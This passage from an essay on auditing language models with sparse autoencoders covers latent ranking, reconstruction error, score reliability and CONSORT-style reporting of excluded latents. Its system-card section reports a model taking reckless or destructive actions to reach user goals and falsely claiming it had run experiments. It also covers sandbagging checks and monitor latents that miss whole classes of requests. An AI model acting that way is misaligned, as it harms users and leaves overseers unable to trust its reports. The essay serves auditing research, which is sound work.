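Averaging over tokens also lowers the rank of latents that fire rarely. A latent whose activation rises by 10 on one token in 1,000 has an average increase of 0.01, so it ranks below one whose activation rises by 0.1 on every token, for an average of 0.1. An audit that examines only the top of the list could miss the rarely firing latents that a minimum firing count also removes. Auditors could reduce the problem by also ranking latents by their largest increase on any token, but that would let in more noise.

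The cutoff also matters. The ten latents that Wang and colleagues selected ranked from 10th to 573rd, and six of them ranked below 200th. A cutoff of 200 would have excluded those six, though not the toxic persona latent. None of the ten came from the last 400 or so of the 1,000 candidates, which is some evidence that few strong latents ranked below 1,000th. But this is only an extrapolation, because the researchers didn't steer with any of the remaining 2.1 million latents.

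*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) does use a cutoff, keeping the 200 latents with the largest increases and the 200 with the largest decreases in each training domain, such as one kind of bad advice. Its researchers then chose among these by hand using the explanations, giving priority to latents about jailbreaks, harmful content, deception, mockery and refusal, and to those that appeared in several domains. This is a practical way to find latents similar to known ones, but it makes the audit depend on explanations again, because a latent that ranks first could still be left out if its explanation is vague or unexpected.

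Finally, this kind of ranking needs something to compare. Wang and colleagues describe their case as relatively straightforward because they had a model from before the harmful training and knew which misbehaviour they were trying to explain. In a partial test of a harder case, they ranked latents using only the training data, without the prompts designed to reveal misalignment. The toxic persona latent and three latents for sarcastic characters were still among the top 100. An auditor who read those 100 explanations might well have become suspicious, but the researchers don't know how well the steering stage would work without a known behaviour to measure.

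### From latents to transcripts in system cards

System cards are the reports that AI companies publish about the testing of a new model. *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's methods for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an SAE trained about two thirds of the way through the network. Anthropic identified important latents by gradient attribution, which in its usual form estimates the effect of latent *i* on some output *y* as

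effectᵢ ≈ *z*ᵢ × ∂*y*/∂*z*ᵢ

Attribution is the latent's activation multiplied by how quickly the output *y* changes with it, or roughly how much *y* would fall if the activation went to zero. The latents' labels include "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". Attribution's advantage over activation differences is that it can pick out a latent that fires weakly but strongly affects the output. The result still depends on which transcripts and which output the auditors choose, and the estimate can be wrong when the effect isn't proportional to the activation.

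Findings of this kind are mostly presence claims. For example, in the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. According to Anthropic's interpretability analyses, the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. A list of unexplained latents could not refute this finding, though a reader might question whether the label "transgressive" is accurate.

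By September, Anthropic was also using a method that doesn't need a dictionary of latents. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a natural language autoencoder, which turns the activation at a chosen token directly into a written explanation. An agent used this tool to look for places where the model's internal state differed from what it had said. In one coding session, an early version of the model wrote that a new game strategy had won "in my runs", although it had no way to run code. The explanations at those tokens described a made-up experiment.

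This avoids the problem of missing labels, but now the selection is among transcripts. Anthropic applied the method to transcripts that its monitoring had flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of the model. It lists ten patterns of behaviour, such as leaving out a caveat the model represents as important, but does not say how many transcripts it examined or how often each pattern appeared. Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns indicated significant misalignment. That conclusion doesn't readily extend to unflagged transcripts, which is where any evidence of well-concealed intentions would be.

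The same card's check for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, better supports a claim of absence. Anthropic randomly sampled 500 transcripts from biology and chemistry evaluations and 300 from cybersecurity evaluations. A grader model gave none of them more than 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. With no clear cases in either sample, the true rate is probably below 0.6% for the biology and chemistry evaluations and below 1% for the cybersecurity evaluations. These limits apply only to sandbagging that the grader could recognise from the text, but readers can see what Anthropic searched and how much. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists another section on the model's internals in the November card, so how Anthropic chooses transcripts for such analyses remains relevant.

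Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a much broader absence claim, arguing that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" in the models it covers. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, the training processes actually used, and the alignment assessment. The alignment assessment alone supports only the weaker "unlikely". Combining several kinds of evidence makes sense when each could miss the problem, but it helps less if all four would miss it for the same reason, as with several latents for one concept.

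### What the SAE fails to rebuild

Even an audit that explained every latent correctly would not have explained the whole activation. If *e* is the reconstruction error, the part that the SAE fails to rebuild, then

*x* = *Dz* + *b* + *e*

Labels on the latents describe only the reconstruction *Dz*, not the error *e*. Suppose an SAE reproduces 90% of the variation in a model's activations, and a dangerous concept accounts for 0.5% of that variation. The concept could lie entirely within the missing 10%. This is a practical concern for rare concepts, because ordinary training gives an SAE little reason to learn them.

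The problem also affects audits that rank latents. If Δ again means the average after training minus the average before, and the auditors use the same SAE both times, *b* cancels and

Δ*x* = *D*Δ*z* + Δ*e*

A ranking of latents is based only on Δ*z*. If training gave the model a new direction that the dictionary lacks, most of the change could end up in Δ*e*, and the top latents might be side effects. Wang and colleagues used an SAE trained on the base version of GPT-4o, before its training as an assistant. They expected brief further training to leave the model's representations much the same, and their steering results suggest the SAE captured important directions. For longer training, they suggest auditors might need other tools, such as crosscoders, which can learn one dictionary from both versions of a model.

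Auditors can at least measure the problem by comparing the length of Δ*e* with that of Δ*x*. A large ratio would indicate that the latents describe only part of what changed, but the auditors still wouldn't know what the rest means. They can also train a probe for any concept they can name. A probe is a simple classifier that takes the whole activation vector, including *e*, as input. It needs examples of the concept, so it can't replace an open-ended search.

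### Latents that miss their own concept

A latent can also have a good label and still fail to fire on much of what the label describes. Tian and colleagues measured the sensitivity of latents in their million-latent SAE using ten new passages written for each latent. Of the 1,347 latents with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 (6.1%) fired on half or fewer of their passages, and 23 (1.7%) fired on a fifth or fewer.

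Poorly written passages don't seem to explain the failures. Human judges compared 62 passages that had failed to activate a latent with examples that did activate it. They rated 79% of these passages indistinguishable from the examples, close to the 83% for passages that had activated the latent. Only one of the 62 seemed unrelated.

The shares of 6.1% and 1.7% may be too low for the whole dictionary, since the study's filters tended to keep the more sensitive latents. Sensitivity scores were almost uncorrelated with firing frequency (−0.06) and only modestly correlated with interpretability (0.24), so an auditor can't use either to predict which latents will miss cases.

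A latent's misses matter most when auditors use it as a monitor. If a latent fires on half of all harmful requests and its misses are random, it will miss five requests in a row only about 3% of the time. But the misses may follow a pattern. In feature absorption, a known problem, a general latent doesn't fire when a more specific one does, so a latent for mathematics may not fire on algebra. A latent for harmful requests could likewise miss every request about poisons because another latent fires on them instead. If someone then sent five requests about poisons, the monitor would miss all five. To find such gaps, auditors have to test the latent on new examples of each type of request they want it to catch.

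## What should a report on explained latents disclose?

Van der Ben and colleagues, who tested how much interpretability scores depend on how researchers run a pipeline, give the most detailed guidance on reporting them. Their checklist would make scores easier to compare, but researchers could complete every field without disclosing how many latents they left out.

### How much scores depend on the pipeline

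One study scored latents from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, changing one factor at a time: the corpus (the Pile, the web collection C4, Wikipedia or computer code), the random draw of example passages (five draws), the explainer (two) or the wording of each explanation (four). It used four scores: simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, which measures whether the passages that activate a latent most strongly are the ones that match its explanation.

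To measure reliability they used the intraclass correlation coefficient,

ICC = σ²(between) / [σ²(between) + σ²(within)]

The first variance measures how much latents differ from one another, and the second measures how much the score of a single latent changes when researchers repeat the test under other conditions. If the two are equal, the ICC is 0.5, and van der Ben and colleagues call anything lower poor. An estimate can even fall slightly below zero, when repeated scores for one latent differ at least as much as scores for different latents. The results for Pythia-160M were:

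| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Draw of passages | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Explainer | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

The researchers also estimated how much each choice contributes to the variation in scores. They modeled each score as an overall average plus random effects for the latent, the corpus, the draw and so on, and estimated the variance of each effect. The design of the SAE accounted for 0% to 3% of the variation in seven of the eight combinations of model and score, and 15% in the other (detection on Apertus-8B). Pipeline choices accounted for the rest. These percentages add up to about 100 without any share for differences between latents, so they show only how the choices compare with one another, not how much of a score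 reflects the latent itself.

On Pythia-160M, average simulation scores varied more across draws of passages than across SAE designs. Five draws of passages for a single SAE averaged between −0.12 and 0.52, a spread of 0.65, while three SAE designs averaged between 0.60 and 0.76, a spread of 0.15.

That second spread is suspiciously large. If each latent's passages were drawn independently at random, chance differences would mostly cancel out over 239 latents, and the averages should differ by only a few hundredths. In both language models, the third draw also had the highest average (0.52 and 0.46) and the fifth had the lowest (−0.12 and −0.13). The cause was probably something shared by all the latents in a draw, such as a random seed that picked the same ranks from every latent's list of strongest passages. Other pipelines may therefore be less sensitive to the draw than these figures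 suggest.

The rankings of latents were also unstable, which a shift affecting all latents equally would not explain. On Pythia-160M, the top ten latents by simulation score from two draws had roughly 0.3 latents in common on average, compared with 0.4 expected by chance. By detection score, they shared fewer than one. Detection rankings were unstable partly because the test used ten firing and ten non-firing passages with yes-or-no answers, so scores could only move in steps of 0.05. Many latents must have tied, which makes membership of the top ten partly arbitrary.

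Comparing the explanations would not have revealed the instability. One latent received exactly the same explanation, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", in three of its five draws, but its simulation scores in those draws were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01.

### What the checklist leaves out

On the strength of these results, van der Ben and colleagues propose that every paper report five things:

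- **Corpus:** its name, size and subject matter.
- **Sampling:** the number of activating passages for each latent and how the researchers chose them.
- **Draws:** the number of independent draws, with an acknowledgement if there was only one.
- **Explainer:** the model's name and version.
- **Stability:** the ICC, the overlap between top-ranked latents, or both.

"Sampling" here means choosing passages for a latent, not choosing latents. No field covers how many latents the researchers excluded or why.

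Their own study shows how much this can hide. They drew 300 candidate latents at random for Pythia-160M and 2,000 for Apertus-8B, aiming for about 250 active ones in each. Of these, 258 and 264 activated on at least one passage across the four corpora. Requiring ten activating passages would have left 143 and 130, or 48% of the Pythia candidates but only 6.5% of the Apertus ones. The paper gives all these counts in its text or appendix, but another paper could follow the checklist exactly and omit them.

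The paper attributes the low yield on Apertus to how rarely its latents fire, which is on 0.24% of tokens on average. But the corpus had 320,000 tokens, so the average latent should have fired almost 800 times. Either a few latents account for most of the firing, or the activity threshold, which was an activation of 100 on Apertus and 0.1 on Pythia, removed many others. Readers could tell which if they knew how many candidates never fired and how many fired only below 100.

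The paper says the choice of corpus introduces "a small selection bias" because it determines which latents researchers can score. That may be right about differences between corpora, but it doesn't cover the 87% of Apertus candidates that were inactive on all four corpora. If those latents' pass rate on a test were 10 percentage points lower than the active ones', leaving them out would raise the overall pass rate by almost 9 points. Nobody has scored them, so the size of the bias is unknown.

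### How clinical trials report exclusions

Medical researchers face a similar problem. A trial that enrols 500 patients and reports on 380 may mislead readers if the other 120 dropped out because the treatment made them ill. Many journals therefore endorse CONSORT, the Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials, first published in 1996. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) presents the current version, which has a 30-item checklist and a diagram that follows participants from enrolment to analysis. Researchers state how many people each group lost or excluded after randomisation, and why.

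The companion guide, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, strongly recommends the diagram but doesn't prescribe a format. It also distinguishes people lost to follow-up from people the investigators chose to exclude. SAE researchers could usefully make the same distinction between latents that never fired, which nobody could have scored on that corpus, and latents that fired but didn't meet a selection rule.

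Trials differ from SAE studies at the enrolment stage. Excluding people before randomisation doesn't make a trial's two groups less comparable, so under the guide, the number excluded is relevant only to how widely the results apply, and it is acceptable that this number is often unavailable. With SAEs, the early exclusions matter most, because a pass rate is usually taken to describe the whole dictionary. They are also easier to count, since researchers know exactly how many latents a dictionary has.

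CONSORT's record suggests that a reporting standard helps, but that many trial reports follow it only partly. A review of 16,604 trials found that 25 of 27 checklist items were reported more completely in journals that endorsed CONSORT, although this doesn't prove that endorsement was the cause. *Reporting of participant flow diagrams in published reports of randomized trials* (Hopewell, Hirst and colleagues, 2011) examined 469 trial reports from 2009 and found a diagram in 56% of them. Of the 236 diagrams it analysed in detail, only 18 were complete, and 35% gave the number of people excluded from the main analysis.

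Much of the information missing from the diagrams was elsewhere in the article. In a sample of 54 reports with incomplete diagrams, half the diagrams gave the number of participants analysed, but 94% of the reports gave it somewhere. Finding the missing details took a median of six minutes per article. Papers on SAEs often scatter their counts in the same way, so putting them in one place has some value.

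### A proposed coverage statement

The table sets out a proposed coverage statement for SAEs. The last column fills it in for *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, which discloses more than most papers.

| Item | What to state | The Boltz-1 study |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Number of latents | 2,048 |
| Corpus | Source, size and what counts as firing | 196,175 amino acids from the protein database SwissProt; a latent fires when it reaches 60% of its maximum |
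| Silent latents | Number that never fired | **Not in the main text** for this layer |
| Filters | Each rule, the number it removed, and whether researchers set it before seeing scores | Only the 20th to 60th percentiles of frequency, chosen after an earlier null result; **number removed not in the main text**. A density screen then removed 9 of 150 |
| Sampling | Number eligible, number drawn and method | 150 drawn; **number eligible not in the main text** |
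| Pass threshold | Test, cutoff and chance level | At least 50% correct at finding the odd one out of five; chance is 20% |
| Pass rate | Passes, latents scored and margin of error | 17 of 141, or 12.1%, give or take 5.4 points |
| Explained share by count | Share of the dictionary, with lowest and highest possible rates | **Not in the main text**; between about 1.3% and 4.5% by the estimate below |
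| Explained share by activation | The same, weighted by firing frequency | **Not in the main text** |
| Token-identity latents | Definition, and pass rate with and without them | At least half of firings on one amino acid; 12.1% with them, 2.6% without |

The explained share of the dictionary depends considerably on the number of silent latents, which is not reported. The frequency band covers 40% of the latents that fire, 94% of the sample passed the density screen, and 12.1% of those passed the test. Multiplying these percentages gives an explained share of 4.5% of the latents that fire. If all 2,048 latents fire, this is also the explained share of the dictionary, but any silent latents would lower the dictionary's share.

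But many of them may not. A separate analysis in the same paper counted 12,204 live latents over 21 layers. If every layer's dictionary has 2,048 latents, only 28% are live on average. At that rate, the explained share for this layer would be 1.3%, less than a third of the other estimate. The range of possible pass rates for the whole dictionary would also widen, from 4.5–67% to 1.3–91%. The researchers must have had the exact count when they calculated the percentiles, so they could have reported it in a few words.

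None of this undermines the study's main finding, but it matters to anyone using the 12.1% as a fact about the SAE.

### Would it cost too much?

Most of the statement takes almost no extra work. A pipeline has to record when latents fire before it can explain them, so the researchers already have the number of silent latents, the number each filter removed and the frequencies needed to calculate the activation-weighted share. The main additional work is scoring a sample of the excluded latents.

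The earlier figures from Paulo and colleagues are a useful baseline. They estimated that explaining a million latents with Llama 3.1 70B would cost $200, and scoring them by detection about $5,900. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, detection would cost about $55,000, and the slowest form of simulation about $2.2 million.

The cost of recent methods varies even more, because some researchers use stronger models or agents that run several experiments on each latent. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026), interpreting one latent with GPT-5.2 costs about $0.0235. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an agent that revises its hypothesis four times, which takes 13 calls to a language model and costs 34 times as much as a single attempt. The agent still costs only $0.006 per latent with a small model and less than $0.13 with the most capable ones.

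| Method | Cost per latent | 200 excluded latents | 100,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection with Llama (Paulo and colleagues) | $0.006 | $1.20 | $588 |
| Agent with a small model | $0.006 | $1.20 | $600 |
| GPT-5.2 in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* | $0.0235 | $4.70 | $2,350 |
| Agent with a frontier model | Under $0.13 | Under $26 | Under $13,000 |
| Odd-one-out test in the Boltz-1 study | $0.20 | $41 | $20,400 |

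These figures cover different work, so they don't show which method is the best value. A follow-up sample of 200 latents is affordable with any of these methods, but scoring a whole dictionary may not be. The most demanding agents are an exception. *From Input to Output* (2026) uses an agent that needs about 758,000 tokens per latent, so 200 latents would take about 150 million. The paper tested this agent on 100 latents, and a more expensive alternative based on Claude Code on only 25. With 25 latents, a pass rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 16 points.

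High cost is also a reason to filter latents. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* interprets at most 100 active latents per prompt, chosen for their estimated effect on the output, out of an average of 4,188 active in Llama 3.2 1B. This reduces the cost per prompt from about $98 to $2.35. The saving is sensible, but it leaves at least 97% of the active latents unexplained.

The stability field in the checklist by van der Ben and colleagues takes more compute to fill in than the counts do. Their test of five draws used 5,970 language model calls for 239 latents, or about five per latent per draw. For latents that rarely fire, most of the compute may go to processing enough text to find examples, which none of these estimates includes.

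### Arbitrary thresholds and dead latents

A critic could argue that a coverage figure is only as meaningful as the thresholds used to calculate it. A looser pass threshold would have more than tripled the number of passes in the Boltz-1 study. Minimum activations and frequency limits are just as arbitrary.

Common thresholds would not solve this. Activations in Apertus run into the hundreds or thousands, while those in Pythia are mostly in single digits, so one activation cutoff could not work for both. CONSORT avoids the problem by standardising what researchers report, not how they design or analyse the trial. SAE researchers could do the same, and could also publish a file with every latent's firing count and score so that readers can apply their own cutoffs. Researchers could still choose a threshold because it gives a good result, so the proposed statement includes whether they set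 each rule before seeing the scores.

The objection that dead latents are irrelevant is partly right. When many latents are dead, a low explained share may reflect a wasteful dictionary more than poor explanations, so it is a poor choice for the only headline figure.

A report should still state the number of dead latents. That number depends on the text, so without it readers also can't tell how well the corpus suited the SAE.

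Each report also needs to define "dead". The term "double blind" has been similarly ambiguous in medicine. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a study of 200 trials described as double blind, in which researchers had blinded 18 different combinations of people. The guide advises stating who was blinded instead of relying on the label. For an SAE, the equivalent is to write "never fired in 10 million tokens" or "fired fewer than 15 times".

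### When scoring noise is larger than selection bias

The hardest objection to answer is that correcting for excluded latents achieves little if the scores of the included ones are unreliable. In the Boltz-1 study, the judge model at first identified the odd one out in only 17% of trials on 20 control latents known to track a single amino acid. Raising the judge's output limit from 16 to 512 tokens increased its accuracy to 97%, a larger change than most filters could produce.

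Random, independent scoring errors tend to cancel out in an average over many latents, but scoring more latents doesn't correct for selection bias, because the latents a filter removed are still missing. On Pythia-160M, average detection scores stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 over the five draws, even though the ranking of individual latents changed almost completely.

Pass rates are less forgiving than averages, because random errors can bias them. Suppose a share *p* of latents should pass, and the test gets each latent wrong with probability *ε*. The expected pass rate is

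*p*(1 − *ε*) + (1 − *p*)*ε*

If 80% of latents should pass a test with a 10% error rate, 74% will pass. If only 5% should pass, 14% will, and about two thirds of those passes will be mistakes. So when pass rates are low, researchers should measure the error rate before they calculate an explained share. They can do this with control latents whose meaning they already know, as the Boltz-1 researchers did.

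Filters can also change stability measures such as the ICC. Suppose true scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 across latents, and repeated scores for the same latent have a standard deviation of 0.1. The ICC is then 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01), or 0.8. If a filter keeps only latents with similar scores and halves the standard deviation across latents to 0.1, the ICC falls to 0.5, although the test is just as precise. Two papers could therefore report different stability for the same pipeline only because they excluded different latents. Reports should state coverage alongside stability figures for the same reason they should state it alongside pass rates.

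### What to require

The strongest case is for requiring reports to state the size of the dictionary, the corpus, how many latents each rule removed, how many were scored and how the researchers chose the scored latents. These details take almost no effort to report, and scoring noise cannot make them wrong. They also let readers work out the possible range of results.

A report should include the explained share, which is coverage multiplied by the pass rate, only when the scores pass a basic reliability check. If the ICC is close to zero, the share looks precise but is unreliable. Token-identity results are worth including when the claim is about concepts, and activation-weighted shares when it is about typical activity. Requiring them in every report would be premature, because they depend on definitions and corpora that researchers haven't agreed on.

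Papers that compare SAE designs should routinely score a sample of excluded latents, because unequal coverage can reverse the ranking. This matters less in a paper that only needs a few well-understood latents for an experiment.

Experience with CONSORT suggests that authors will leave gaps even when a journal endorses the standard. SAE researchers have an advantage because the software that applies the filters can count the latents it removes. If shared tools such as EleutherAI's Delphi printed those counts with every set of scores, authors would have them without extra work.
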